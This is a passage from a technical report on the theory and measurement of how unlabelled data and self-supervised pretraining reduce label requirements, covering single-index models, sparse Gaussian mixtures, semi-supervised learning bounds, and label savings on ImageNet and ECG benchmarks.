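The reason is that u gives only part of w. The inputs have the same variance in every direction perpendicular to u, so even unlimited unlabelled data contain no information about the rest of w. With η = 0.45, the missing part has length 0.89. Finding it from noisy labels takes on the order of d of them, whatever the algorithm. (If η = 1, nothing is missing, and the learner needs only a few labels to confirm that u is the answer and to determine its sign.)

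If the learner froze the representation, as in the earlier sections, and fitted a function of uᵀx alone, the number of labels it needs would not depend on d. But in the simulated example, even the best function of uᵀx explains only 5% of the variance of the noise-free labels, so most of the benefit comes from adjusting the pretrained direction.

### Better supervised algorithms

The lower bound of order d² applies to one algorithm, and ordinary least squares does much better on the same example. For Gaussian inputs with covariance Σ,

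E[xy] = Σw · E[φ′(wᵀx)],

so least squares, which multiplies by Σ⁻¹, estimates w times the average slope of φ. For φ(z) = z³ − 3z, the average slope is zero on unstretched inputs. The stretch raises the variance of wᵀx to 1 + λη², which makes the average slope 3λη².

In the simulated example this slope is 0.61, and the part of y that least squares treats as noise has variance 10.4. About 120,000 labels are enough for least squares to reach an overlap of 0.9 with w, whereas the random start failed with 1.5 million. In the example with η = 1 and λ = 0.5, where online gradient descent fails with any amount of data, least squares needs only about 38,000 labels. Least squares uses no unlabelled data and doesn't require knowledge of φ.

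As in the factor model, a supervised learner could run principal component analysis on its own labelled inputs. It could estimate u from half of them, ignoring their labels, and then run gradient descent on the other half. So the reduction from d² to d comes from using the input distribution and doesn't require a separate unlabelled dataset. Additional inputs matter more when the stretch is weak, because principal component analysis then needs many more of them.

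Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data*, rule out the least-squares shortcut by rescaling wᵀx to have variance 1 before applying φ. They find the same kind of trap even with unlimited labelled data, and show that rescaling the learner's own input to φ in the same way removes it. This correction is similar to batch normalisation. They also precondition the gradient, multiplying it by the inverse of the estimated covariance.

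These corrections don't close the whole gap for their algorithm. If ℓ = 3 and the stretch stays fixed as d grows, their bound is about d³ labels from a random start and about d from the stretched direction. The first number is only an upper bound, though, and other supervised methods do better:

- Braun, Ha and Imaizumi (2025), in *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data*, let the length of the weight vector vary and use a loss that rewards correlation with the labels without penalising large predictions. Under their assumptions, ordinary online gradient descent then needs about d^(ℓ−1) labels when the stretch is fixed, and no estimate of the covariance.
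- Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, train the two layers of a network with different step sizes. On unstretched inputs, a large enough step in the second layer reduces the requirement for h₃ from about d² labels to almost d. This matches the saving from reusing examples, but the method uses each example only once.

### When neither kind of data is enough alone

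*Semi-Supervised Sparse Gaussian Classification* (Azar and Nadler, 2024) gives stronger evidence that unlabelled data can help an efficient learner. In the simplest version of the problem, two equally common classes have means μ and −μ, with independent noise of variance 1 in every coordinate. Only q of the d coordinates of μ are nonzero, all with the same magnitude, and the learner has to find them.

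A learner with n labels can reverse the signs of the inputs in one class and average all the inputs. The average at a relevant coordinate is then about √(n‖μ‖²/q) standard deviations from zero. With d = 100,000 coordinates, q = 100 relevant ones, ‖μ‖² = 3 and n = 200 labels, that is 2.4 standard deviations. But about 1,400 irrelevant coordinates are at least that far from zero by chance, so most of the 100 largest averages would belong to irrelevant coordinates.

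These labels can still eliminate most of the irrelevant coordinates. Azar and Nadler's method keeps the coordinates that stand out most, then runs principal component analysis on only those coordinates of the unlabelled inputs. The relevant coordinates can be detected without labels because they all change sign with the class and so vary together. The labels also determine which end of the resulting direction belongs to which class.

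Let q = d^α with α below 1/2, and let n = 2βq log(d)/‖μ‖². A relevant coordinate then stands out by √(2β log d) standard deviations, and roughly d^(1−β) irrelevant coordinates stand out as much by chance. Labels alone are enough if d^(1−β) is below q, which requires β > 1 − α. If the number m of unlabelled inputs grows as q^γ, principal component analysis works when d^(1−β) is below q^γ, which requires only β > 1 − γα.

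For the example above, where α = 0.4, these conditions give the following thresholds. They are exact only in the limit of large d.

| Unlabelled inputs | Labels needed by this method |
|---|---|
| None | 460 |
| Growing as q^1.5 | 307 |
| Growing as q^1.9 | 184 |
| Growing as q² | A few, to name the classes |

Below the threshold in the first row, no supervised method can reliably beat guessing in the limit, however much computing time it has, so a better supervised algorithm can't close the gap as it can in the stretched-direction example. But the saving is modest. Until m reaches order q², it is at most a factor of (1 − α)/(1 − 2α), which is 3 in this example.

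With unlimited computing time, a learner could find the relevant coordinates from unlabelled data alone once m is large compared with q log d. It could test every set of 100 coordinates, but there are about 10³⁴² of them. All known efficient methods that use only unlabelled data need on the order of q² inputs. When m is between these two amounts, the extra labels make up for limited computing power.

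The claim that no efficient method can succeed with unlabelled data alone in this range depends on the *low-degree conjecture*, which concerns polynomials in the data whose degree is slightly larger than the logarithm of the size of the data. If none of them can distinguish data with hidden structure from pure noise, the conjecture implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can do so reliably. Azar and Nadler prove that these polynomials fail when γ < 2 and β < 1/2 − α, which means fewer than about 77 labels in the example. Adding that few labels would therefore not help an efficient learner. They conjecture that the problem remains hard up to the threshold of their own method.

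The conjecture is plausible for this problem, but it doesn't hold for every problem. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, discusses how far low-degree lower bounds should count as evidence of real hardness, and *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) gives a problem for which the method's prediction is wrong.

Azar and Nadler also tested the method in simulations with the same d, q and ‖μ‖², averaging over 50 random datasets. With 200 labels and enough unlabelled inputs, their method came close to the lowest possible error rate of 4.2%, while methods that used only one kind of data did much worse. All the methods were given q, and the data came from the Gaussian model that the theorem assumes.

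## When unlabelled data cannot reduce the number of labels

In every case so far where unlabelled data reduced the number of labels needed, the distribution of the inputs contained some information about the labels. Without that information, premise 3 can fail, as Mourtada's theorem showed for linear targets. Older work studies the same problem for classification, where the simplest case is a threshold on a line.

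### A threshold on a line

Each input is a single number, labelled without noise as 1 if it is at most an unknown threshold t and 0 otherwise. A supervised learner can guess that t is the largest input labelled 1. Its error exceeds ε only if none of the n labelled inputs falls in the stretch just below t that holds a share ε of all inputs. The chance of this is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). So ln(1/δ)/ε labels are enough for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

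Suppose the learner also has unlimited unlabelled data and therefore knows the input distribution exactly. It can take the largest input labelled 1 and the smallest labelled 0, and pick the point that splits the probability between them in half. Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, proved that this method needs about ln(1/δ)/(2ε) labels and that no method does much better. For an error of 1% with probability 99%, the supervised learner needs about 460 labels and the one that knows the distribution needs about 265. Their proof implies that any method needs at least 227.

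The shape of a continuous distribution doesn't change how many labels it takes to learn a threshold. We can stretch and squeeze the line until the inputs are evenly spread, and any threshold is still a threshold afterwards. Two well-separated clusters are therefore no easier than an even spread, because the threshold might run through the middle of a cluster.

Ben-David and colleagues proved a similar result for noisy labels that depend on whether the input lies in one of up to q intervals. A learner needs on the order of (2q + ln(1/δ))/ε² labels, whether or not it is given the input distribution. They conjectured that for any class of rules, some supervised learner needs at most a constant times as many labels as the best learner that is given the input distribution. The constant may depend on the class of rules, but not on the distribution.

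This still allows a large saving. A threshold is one unknown number, so the example has no high input dimension to remove. In a class with many dimensions, the "constant" could be as large as d.

### Rules for which the input distribution helps

Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, largely confirmed the conjecture for classes with a finite *VC dimension* V, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Suppose the class includes the two rules that give every input the same label. If the supervised learner may make twice the error, it then needs at most about V log(1/ε) times as many labels as a learner that knows the distribution. But they proved that no single constant bounds this ratio for all classes.

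Their counterexample uses inputs of d bits, with a label that copies one of them. Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019) analysed a simpler version in *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning*. One bit is a fair coin, and each of the others is 1 with a small probability p. The learner doesn't know which bit is fair.

Suppose d is a billion, p is 0.01 and the label copies the fair bit. After six labels, three of them 1, about 970 of the other bits still match every label by chance. Ruling them all out takes about 10 labels, or about 20 if d is 10¹⁸. But 40 unlabelled inputs are enough to find the fair bit, because it is almost certainly the only bit that is 1 in at least ten of them. The learner then only has to decide whether the label copies this bit or is nearly always 0. Seven labels are enough to decide this with 99% confidence, however large d is.

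Unlabelled data removes the dependence on d here, but that dependence was only logarithmic, as it is for the number of labels needed to find the relevant coordinates of a sparse target. Golovnev and colleagues proved that the gap is of order log d. Their explicit lower bound is loose, and for inputs of a billion bits it rules out only learners that use a single label.

They also proved that there is essentially no gap if the label can be any function of the input. Suppose the inputs whose labels the learner hasn't seen make up a share Z of the distribution. For every target, there is another that agrees with it on all the labelled inputs and disagrees on all the others. Whatever the learner predicts, its error is at least Z/2 for one of the two. A supervised learner that memorises its examples has an error of at most Z, so knowing the distribution can at best halve the error.

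| What the label may depend on | Largest saving from knowing the input distribution |
|---|---|
| A threshold on a line | A factor of about 2 |
| Any function of the input | A constant factor |
| One of d bits | A factor of order log d |
| Which side of a plane the input is on, in d dimensions | Unknown, between a constant and order d |

The last row is the closest to the argument for self-supervised learning, and Golovnev and colleagues left it open.

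### Constant factors and learning rates

Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, use a stricter standard, counting unlabelled data as helpful only if it makes the worst-case excess risk shrink at a faster rate as n grows, with m a fixed function of n. They point out that reducing the risk from d/n to 1/n doesn't meet this standard. Their negative results therefore don't exclude a reduction from σ²d/n to σ²k/n, which is large but leaves the rate at 1/n.

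One of their arguments limits every saving in this report. A supervised learner with n + m labels can ignore m of them and do whatever a semi-supervised learner does with n labels and m unlabelled inputs. So adding m unlabelled inputs can't lower the best achievable risk more than adding m labelled ones. If the supervised risk falls as 1/n, then 99 unlabelled inputs per label can reduce it at most 100-fold. The rate itself can improve only if m grows faster than n.

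The same argument shows that a problem no supervised learner can solve remains unsolvable with any finite amount of unlabelled data that depends only on n. This is consistent with the example from Darnstädt and colleagues, which uses bit strings of unlimited length. In that example, no fixed number of labels is enough for a supervised learner to do noticeably better than guessing, while a semi-supervised learner needs a number of labels that doesn't depend on the length. But the semi-supervised learner's unlabelled data has to grow with the logarithm of the length, so no fixed amount is enough for all lengths.

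Göpfert and colleagues also constructed a problem in which the rate does improve. It has two possible inputs, A and B. A occurs with probability 1/2 + β, where β may be positive or negative. The label is 1 with probability 1/2 + β for A and 1/2 − β for B. The best prediction is therefore 1 for the more common input and 0 for the other, and a learner can find it by counting inputs without using labels. With m = n², the learner's excess risk is of order 1/n, compared with 1/√n for supervised learning.

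If the label's bias has the same sign as β but can have any size, the improvement disappears. The two inputs may be so close to equally common that no sample size fixed in advance is enough to tell which is more common, even when a wrong guess would cause a large error. Someone who knew the distribution exactly would still need no labels. So a result that assumes exact knowledge of the input distribution may not hold when only a large sample from it is available.

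### Guarantees that unlabelled data can certify

A learner tailored to one input distribution may do badly on another that looks the same in any sample of reasonable size. *Relatively Smart II* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) therefore compares learners only with error guarantees that someone could certify from unlabelled data. A certifier takes n unlabelled inputs and estimates the error that the tailored learner will make with n labels. For every input distribution, the average estimate must be at least the tailored learner's expected error on the hardest rule in the class.

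Suppose this procedure certifies an average error of E for the actual distribution. For noise-free labels with two classes, Dughmi and Pour prove the following for any η between 0 and 1:

- Any supervised learner that picks a rule from the class that fits all its labels has an expected error of at most 128E + η, given 256(n + 1)²/η labels.
- A semi-supervised learner can reach E + η with only n labels and 2n(n + 1)/η unlabelled inputs.

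With n = 100 and η = 0.1, that is 26 million labels for the supervised learner, compared with 100 labels and 202,000 unlabelled inputs for the learner that uses unlabelled data. The 26 million figure is only an upper bound with loose constants. But Dughmi and Pour had already shown that supervised learners need close to n² labels in the worst case, so the loose bound doesn't explain the difference between n² and n.

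The square comes from the birthday paradox. If we draw n inputs at random from a pool of M, putting each one back, the chance of drawing any input twice is at most about n²/(2M). Without repeats, the draws look like a fresh sample from the original distribution. So when M is much larger than n², a certifier can't distinguish the pool from the original distribution, and its guarantee has to hold for the pool as well. The semi-supervised learner collects such a pool, works out the best method for it and applies that method to its n labels.

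Finding the best method may take an enormous amount of computation. Dughmi and Pour's third result covers learners that can access the class of rules only through queries that return the rule that best fits a given set of labelled inputs. A learner that makes a polynomial number of these queries needs at least roughly n² labels for some class, even when given the exact input distribution.

In the proof, one random rule is hidden among a huge number of lopsided ones, which give nearly all inputs the same label. A learner given the hidden rule could test it with a few labels. But for almost any query the learner makes, some lopsided rule fits at least as well as the hidden one, so the answer need never reveal the hidden rule. The result doesn't cover learners that exploit the structure of a particular class. Unlabelled data made learning computationally easier in the previous section, but here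 the difficulty is computing how to use it.

### Mixtures

Unlabelled data is most useful when each class has its own distribution of inputs, so that the unlabelled inputs are a mixture of these distributions. In 1995, Castelli and Cover studied a learner that is given the distributions of two classes, but not which class each belongs to. They showed that its excess risk falls exponentially with the number of labels. In 1996, they extended the analysis to classes whose proportions are unknown.

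In one example, two equally common Gaussian classes have centres μ and −μ and noise of variance 1 in every coordinate. The learner knows the line through the centres but not which end is class +1. To decide, it adds up yᵢμᵀxᵢ over the labelled examples and checks the sign. If s is the length of μ, the sum has mean ns² and variance ns², so the sign is wrong with probability Φ(−s√n), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. This probability falls roughly as e^(−ns²/2). With s = 1, the best possible error rate is 15.9%. The learner's average error rate is 10.8 percentage points above that with one label, 1.6 points with four and 0.1 points with nine, whatever the input dimension.

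In practice the learner has to estimate μ. Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues (2023), in *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?*, found the best possible worst-case excess risk for this model when the learner has both kinds of data. Apart from a factor that depends only on s, and up to constants and logarithms, it is

d/(sn + s³m) = d/(s(n + s²m)),

provided that m is large enough to estimate the direction of μ and n is large enough to determine its sign. An unlabelled input is therefore worth about s² labels, or a quarter of a label when s = 0.5. With d = 1,000 and s = 0.5, 10,000 labels and 2 million unlabelled inputs together count as 510,000 labels. Unlabelled data here reduces the risk about 51-fold compared with the labels alone. But once a few labels have determined the sign, the other labels reduce it by only about 2%.

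The sum n + s²m is never more than twice the larger of its two terms. So a learner that picks the better of supervised learning and clustering followed by naming the clusters achieves the best possible rate. *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion from the exact risk in high dimensions. When the classes are well separated, unsupervised learning does almost as well as learning from labelled and unlabelled data together.

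A constant-factor improvement can still be useful. Țifrea and colleagues took a weighted average of the supervised and unsupervised estimates of μ. In two dimensions, with 20 labels and 2,000 unlabelled inputs, the average beat both estimates at every value of s they tried, most clearly at intermediate values. It could also beat both on real data, in tests on ten datasets, including five pairs of handwritten digits. A learner that uses labels only to name clusters misses this gain, and its error stays at order d/m however many labels it gets.

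The rate of Țifrea and colleagues applies to centres that can point in any direction and to learners with unlimited computing time. It therefore does not conflict with Azar and Nadler's finding that combining labelled and unlabelled data helps much more for sparse mixtures.

### When clusters mislead

These results use an exact model of the classes. A looser assumption, that boundaries between classes run through regions with few inputs, can increase the error. Ben-David and colleagues give an example of two equally common Gaussian classes on a line, with means 0 and 4 and standard deviations 1 and 2. The best threshold misclassifies 8.5% of inputs, while the threshold at the lowest density misclassifies 10.7%. (The paper gives figures twice as large, apparently because it adds the two classes' error rates instead of averaging them.) If the means are 0 and 2 and both standard deviations are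 1, the best threshold is where inputs are most common. The looser assumption is at fault in both cases, because a learner that fitted two Gaussians would find the best threshold.

They also discuss a more precise assumption, that the inputs form q dense regions and the best label is the same throughout each region. A learner that knows the regions needs on the order of (q + ln(1/δ))/ε² labels. They argue that a supervised learner needs at most about d times as many, and present this as a limit on how much unlabelled data can help. But a factor of d is exactly what self-supervised learning should save, according to the argument for it.

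Even this limit is doubtful, because the saving could be larger than d for regions with complicated shapes. The supervised learner divides the space into q cells, each made up of the points closest to one centre. With two cells, the boundary is a straight line or a flat plane, which can't separate a disc from a ring around it.

### Causes and effects

In 2012, Schölkopf and colleagues proposed a way to predict when unlabelled inputs will help, based on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. They assumed that a cause and the mechanism that turns it into an effect are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the other.

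Suppose we want to predict a field's crop yield from its rainfall and soil. The input causes the label, so P(x) describes the cause and P(y | x) describes the mechanism. Measuring rainfall in a million more fields would improve our knowledge of P(x), but not our knowledge of how crops respond to rain. As Țifrea and colleagues summarise the argument, semi-supervised learning then has no advantage over supervised learning.

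For handwritten digits the direction is reversed. The writer first decides on a digit, and this causes the image. The independent parts are now P(y) and P(x | y), and the distribution of the images combines them:

P(x) = Σ_y P(y)P(x | y).

The rule we want to learn, P(y | x) = P(y)P(x | y)/P(x), depends on the same P(y) and P(x | y). Unlabelled images can therefore contain information about it, as they do in the Gaussian mixtures.

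This is a useful guide, but it is too strong in one direction and too weak in the other. Even if P(x) contains no information about the rule, it shows which mistakes would matter most, because errors on rare inputs add little to the total error. The learner that halved the number of labels for a threshold and the learner that found the fair bit both used P(x) this way. Göpfert and colleagues make the same point about problems in which any allowed input distribution can occur with any allowed rule.

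Even when the label causes the input, unlabelled data may not reduce the number of labels needed. If x takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, the classes could be {1, 2} and {3, 4}, or {1, 3} and {2, 4}. We can't tell which split is right from unlabelled data without some restriction on P(x | y), such as requiring it to be Gaussian.

The causal direction can also be hard to determine. A person who labels a photograph looks at it first, so in a sense the photograph causes the label. But the object in front of the camera caused the photograph, and the label is useful because it usually matches the object.

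### Why the two literatures disagree

The negative results assume that any input distribution can occur with any rule in the class. Balcan and Blum (2005) describe this as a "complete disconnect" between the two in the standard model of learning. Even a learner that knows the distribution exactly can't eliminate any of the rules. The positive theorems all assume some connection. Lee and colleagues assume conditional independence, Ge and colleagues assume the informative condition, and HaoChen and colleagues assume an augmentation graph with few links between classes.

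Balcan and Blum express such assumptions as a score for how compatible each rule is with the input distribution. The learner discards the rules with low scores and uses the labels to choose among the rest. But Ben-David and colleagues warn that if every remaining rule differs from the true one on more than a fraction ε of the inputs, the error stays above ε however many labels the learner gets. This is the same approximation error that an imperfect representation causes.

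Even a correct assumption may help only within a narrow range. *Unlabeled Data* (Singh et al., 2008) showed that semi-supervised learning can do much better than supervised learning for large classes of problems. As Göpfert and colleagues describe the result, the label depends smoothly on the input within each of several regions. With n labelled and m unlabelled inputs in d dimensions, the convergence rate improves when the gap between regions is wide enough for the unlabelled data to reveal (more than about m^(−1/d)) but too narrow for the labelled inputs alone to reveal (less than about n^(−1/d)). Ignoring constants, 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled inputs give a range of 0.01 to 0.1 in two dimensions, but 0.63 to 0.79 in 20 dimensions. A learner in high dimensions therefore needs some other structure, such as a low intrinsic dimension, to benefit from assumptions of this kind.

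### Checking the assumption before collecting labels

Ben-David and colleagues complained that there is no reliable way to check whether the usual assumptions hold. Unlabelled data alone can't confirm them. Suppose a test uses only the inputs and indicates that the labels follow the clusters. If we replaced every label with a coin flip, the inputs would be the same, so the test would give the same result even though the labels would no longer be related to the clusters.

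Unlabelled data can confirm or refute claims about the inputs themselves. Dughmi and Pour compare their certifiers to the tests in *testable learning*, which check whether data satisfy a learner's assumptions. Many of these tests need no labels.

Some assumptions about labels also have consequences for the inputs, and then unlabelled data can refute them. If two parts of the input are independent given one of k classes, their covariance is

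Cov(X₁, X₂) = Σ_y P(y)(μ₁y − μ₁)(μ₂y − μ₂)ᵀ,

where μ₁y and μ₂y are the class means of the two parts and μ₁ and μ₂ are their overall means. This matrix has rank at most k − 1. If there are ten classes and the covariance clearly has rank 50, the parts must share something besides the class. But a rank of nine wouldn't prove the assumption, because the parts might share which of ten cameras took the photograph instead of which of ten objects it shows.

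A modest number of labels can show whether a representation suits the task, which unlabelled data can't. If we set aside 400 labelled examples and test a finished predictor on them, the measured error rate is within about 5 percentage points of the true one 95% of the time. The number of examples needed for this accuracy doesn't depend on d, so checking a representation can take far fewer labels than learning without one.

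## Label savings measured in trained models

Researchers measure how many labels pretraining saves by training models, with and without pretraining, on different numbers of labels and comparing their accuracy. If a pretrained model with n labels is as accurate as a supervised one with n̂, the saving is a factor of n̂/n. In the theory for linear predictors, this factor is about d/r, which could be in the thousands for photographs. Measured factors have typically been 10 or less against a good supervised baseline.

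### Photographs

The best-known measurements use ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes, so a hundredth of the labels is about 13 per class. *A Review on Discriminative Self-supervised Learning Methods in Computer Vision* (2024) reports that a ResNet-50 network trained only on labelled photographs reaches 76.5% accuracy with all the labels, 56.4% with a tenth of them and 25.4% with a hundredth.

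Oberman recounts that the CPC v2 method reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, and that a linear probe on SimCLR's features matched a supervised ResNet-50. In 2020, SimCLRv2 reached 80.9% accuracy with 10% of the labels, beating a supervised ResNet-50 trained on all of them. But SimCLRv2 used a much larger network, so this comparison overstates the saving.

Comparing networks of the same size is fairer. *SST* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reached 84.9% accuracy with 10% of the labels using ViT-Huge, a large image transformer. DeiT-III, a supervised version of the same size, reaches 84.8% with all the labels, so the saving is about tenfold. The SST method trains on the labelled photographs, predicts labels for the others, and retrains on its most confident predictions as if people had supplied them. It repeats this for several rounds.

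With 1% of the labels, the same method reached 80.7%, but there is no matching supervised result. *Semi-supervised Vision Transformers at Scale* (2022) didn't train transformers from scratch on 1% of the labels because doing so is very difficult.

The OpenCodePapers leaderboard lists even higher accuracies for DHO, the method in *Simple yet Effective Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation from Vision-Language Models via Dual-Head Optimization* (2025). DHO learns from a model trained on images paired with text that often names the objects, so it indirectly uses something close to labels.

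| Method | 1% of labels | 10% of labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 25.4% | 56.4% | 76.5% |
| SimCLRv2 | – | 80.9% | – |
| SST (ViT-Huge) | 80.7% | 84.9% | – |
| DHO (ViT-Large) | 84.6% | 85.9% | – |
| Supervised DeiT-III (ViT-Huge) | – | – | 84.8% |

The saving can also be very small. *Semi-Supervised Masked Autoencoders* (2026) compares a supervised transformer with one pretrained to fill in hidden patches. With 5,000 labels from CIFAR-10, pretraining raised the accuracy from 47.6% to 54.8%. Interpolating between the supervised results suggests that the supervised transformer would need about 1.4 times as many labels to match that accuracy. On CIFAR-100, pretraining raised the accuracy only from 20.9% to 21.7%, a saving of a factor of about 1.1.

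Larger models pretrained on more photographs do far better with a few labels per class. *LeJEPA* (2025) reports that I-JEPA, pretrained on the large ImageNet-22K collection, reached 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one label per class and 94.8% with ten. So ten labels in total gave better accuracy than 5,000 did for the supervised transformer above. Much of this apparent saving of more than 500-fold comes from a weak baseline and a much larger collection of photographs. The comparison in *LeJEPA* includes no supervised baseline.

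### Heart recordings and other data

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2025) tested how well pretrained models predict from an ECG what an ultrasound of the heart would show. The baseline was S4, a strong supervised network. The table gives the label savings for the three best pretrained models when the baseline is trained on 250 to 1,000 labels.

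| Pretrained model | Share of the baseline's labels it needs | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| ECG-JEPA | 0.11 to 0.42 | 2.4 to 9-fold |
| ECG-CPC | 0.21 to 0.40 | 2.5 to 4.8-fold |
| ECGFounder | 0.30 to 0.62 | 1.6 to 3.3-fold |

The paper's abstract reports a label saving of 3.3 to 9 times, which is the range of the three models' best cases. ECGFounder was pretrained with diagnostic labels, so it doesn't belong in a test of self-supervised learning. Four of the eight pretrained models in the benchmark generally failed to beat the baseline at interpreting adult ECGs, including one pretrained on 9.1 million recordings.

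A weaker baseline makes the saving look much larger. *MS-ECG-FM* (Lewis, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) compares linear probes trained on a pretrained model with linear probes trained on a network with random weights. On a standard set of ECG diagnoses, the pretrained model reached an AUROC of 89.5% with 1% of the labels, while the random network reached 87.0% with all of them. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50%. This suggests a saving of more than 100-fold, but nobody with all those labels would leave the network untrained.

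Label savings also depend on the network and the pretext task. *Reliability-Aware Benchmarking of Self-Supervised Learning in Histopathology Under 1-10% Label Regimes* (2026) pretrained two networks with the same method, BYOL, to classify tissue images. With 10% of the labels on one dataset, a transformer had an AUROC of 72% and a small ResNet had 52%. In *BRepJEPA* (2026), which studies computer-aided design models, predicting the features of hidden parts worked better than reconstructing the parts. The gap was 18.8 points with 80 labelled shapes from one dataset, and it shrank with more labels.

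### How the saving changes as labels increase

Setting the excess risk of a probe with approximation error a, which is a + σ²r/n, equal to that of least squares on the raw input, σ²d/n̂, gives the predicted saving:

n̂/n = d/(r + an/σ²).

If a is zero, pretraining reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of d/r, whatever the value of n. Otherwise the factor shrinks as n grows. With d = 1,000, r = 10, σ² = 1 and a = 0.01, the factor is 91 at 100 labels, 50 at 1,000 and 9 at 10,000. At 99,000 labels it is 1, so pretraining saves nothing. Beyond that it falls below 1, unless the learner adjusts the whole network, in which case it should level off near 1.

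Newell and Deng (2020), in *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, measured the label saving on computer-generated images of ten kinds of object, so they could have as many labels as they wanted. They pretrained networks with four self-supervised methods, fine-tuned all the weights on labelled images, and compared the results with training from scratch. The saving was large with few labels but shrank as labels increased, and it usually disappeared while more labels were still improving accuracy. Pretraining on an eighth of the images made little difference, so a shortage of unlabelled data probably doesn't explain why the saving disappeared.

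They conclude that pretraining mainly reduces overfitting. They argue that if it helped training reach better solutions, some benefit should remain with many labels. This argument isn't strong, because a better starting point can also stop mattering once labels are plentiful. For example, in single-index models without a stretched direction, gradient descent succeeds even from a random start with enough labels.

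On real photographs, too, pretraining helps less as labels increase. In *Selfie* (2019), pretraining improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.4 points with 20% of the labels and by 0.1 points with all of them. *Self-Organizing Visual Prototypes for Non-Parametric Representation Learning* (2025) found that the differences between pretraining methods also tend to shrink with more labels.

The point where the benefit disappears depends on the model. Newell and Deng found larger savings with a larger network, and Zhao and colleagues achieved a tenfold saving at about 128,000 labels. In the ECG experiment, all three pretrained models outperformed the supervised baseline at every number of labels tested. Among them, ECG-JEPA was better than ECG-CPC with fewer than about 1,000 labels but worse with more.

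### Whether the saving has the predicted form

The theory predicts the shape of the error curve as well as the size of the saving. With a fixed representation, the error should fall as 1/n towards a floor, as it did in Lee and colleagues' simulations. *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models* (2026) fitted the curve Cn^(−α) + L₀ to the errors (one minus the AUROC) of five self-supervised models. The exponent α was between 0.10 and 0.13, far below the predicted value of 1.

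In the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in labels reduces the error by about 75% to 80% as much as the previous one did. A 1/n curve can't produce these fits, however high its floor, because each tenfold increase would reduce the error by only a tenth as much as the previous one.

This is evidence against the simple picture of r useful features and a fixed remaining error, but AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks cases and may not improve at the same rate as squared error. My best guess at the reason is that real features don't divide sharply into useful and useless, so more labels let the learner use progressively weaker features.

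A direct test of the factor d/r would vary the input dimension and the number of classes separately, and count the labels needed with and without pretraining. None of the real-data experiments described here does this, though some vary one of the two.

Lewis and colleagues removed leads from the input while keeping the tasks the same. The six limb leads are all combinations of leads I and II, so using six instead of two triples the input dimension without adding information. The AUROC rose only from 90.8% to 91.2% for the pretrained model and from 81.1% to 81.7% for the random network. As with the enlarged pictures of Pope and colleagues, the number of coordinates seems to matter little by itself. But the experiment didn't measure how many labels a learner would need from the raw recordings.

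CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have images of the same size, but 10 and 100 classes respectively. The theory would predict the smaller saving on CIFAR-100 if r grows with k. However, the two datasets also contain different photographs, and CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many labels per class. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) also varied the set of labels, but in supervised pretraining rather than in the downstream task.

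### Effective rank and the number of parameters to change

Two measurements on trained models look as if they might reveal r or k. The first is the *effective rank* of the features. Take the singular values of the feature matrix, which measure how strongly the features vary in each direction, and divide each by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂, …. Then

effective rank = exp(−Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ).

If the features vary equally in q directions and not at all in the others, the effective rank is q. If ten singular values are 1 and the other 990 are 0.01, the effective rank is about 197, although the first ten directions contain 99% of the variance.

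This calculation uses no labels, so it gives the same number for a task with two classes as for one with 100. It also differs from r, because many of the directions may be irrelevant to the label, while a very weak one may be essential. In *NodeJEPA* (2026), which studies networks of linked items, the method of that name had the highest effective rank of the self-supervised methods. But with 5 to 20 labels per class, a variant called Patch-JEPA did as well or better. (The two comparisons didn't use all the same datasets.)

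*LeJEPA* recommends making the features vary equally in every direction, which raises the effective rank to the full number of features. This is the safest choice when the task is unknown, but it is the opposite of keeping only k directions. *LeJEPA* justifies it partly by showing that the probe's weights then vary less between training sets. For least squares, equal variance doesn't reduce the excess risk, because the feature covariance cancels out, leaving σ²p/n. It can help a probe with a penalty on large weights, because the penalty shrinks the weights most in low-variance directions.

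In one of the paper's tests, increasing the number of features from 512 to 2,048 changed ImageNet accuracy only from 75.29% to 75.32%. Extra features could still increase the number of labels needed. With all 1.28 million labels and σ² = 1, the formula gives an estimation error of only 0.0004 for 512 features and 0.0016 for 2,048, but with 1% of the labels, the errors would be 0.04 and 0.16.

The second measurement is the number of parameters that must change to adapt a pretrained model. In 2020, Aghajanyan and colleagues restricted changes in a language model's parameters to a random subspace, and looked for the smallest subspace that gave 90% of the performance of adjusting all the parameters. For RoBERTa, 200 dimensions were enough to reach this threshold when deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases.

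The 200 counts directions in the space of parameters. It is not k, because that task has only two classes, and it is not r, because moving in one of those directions can change every feature at once. It is also not the number of labels needed. If the model's output were linear in the 200 adjustable numbers, the estimation error would be about 200σ²/n, so the number of labels would depend on the noise and the accuracy required.

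Aghajanyan and colleagues also found that larger pretrained models tend to need fewer dimensions, just as larger networks needed shallower adapters in the work of Fukuchi and colleagues. An adapter's depth measures how complicated the correction to the model is, which again is different from k. The theorem of Fukuchi and colleagues allows only one adapter, so it doesn't directly cover LoRA, a popular method that makes low-rank changes to many layers.

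### Other explanations for the savings

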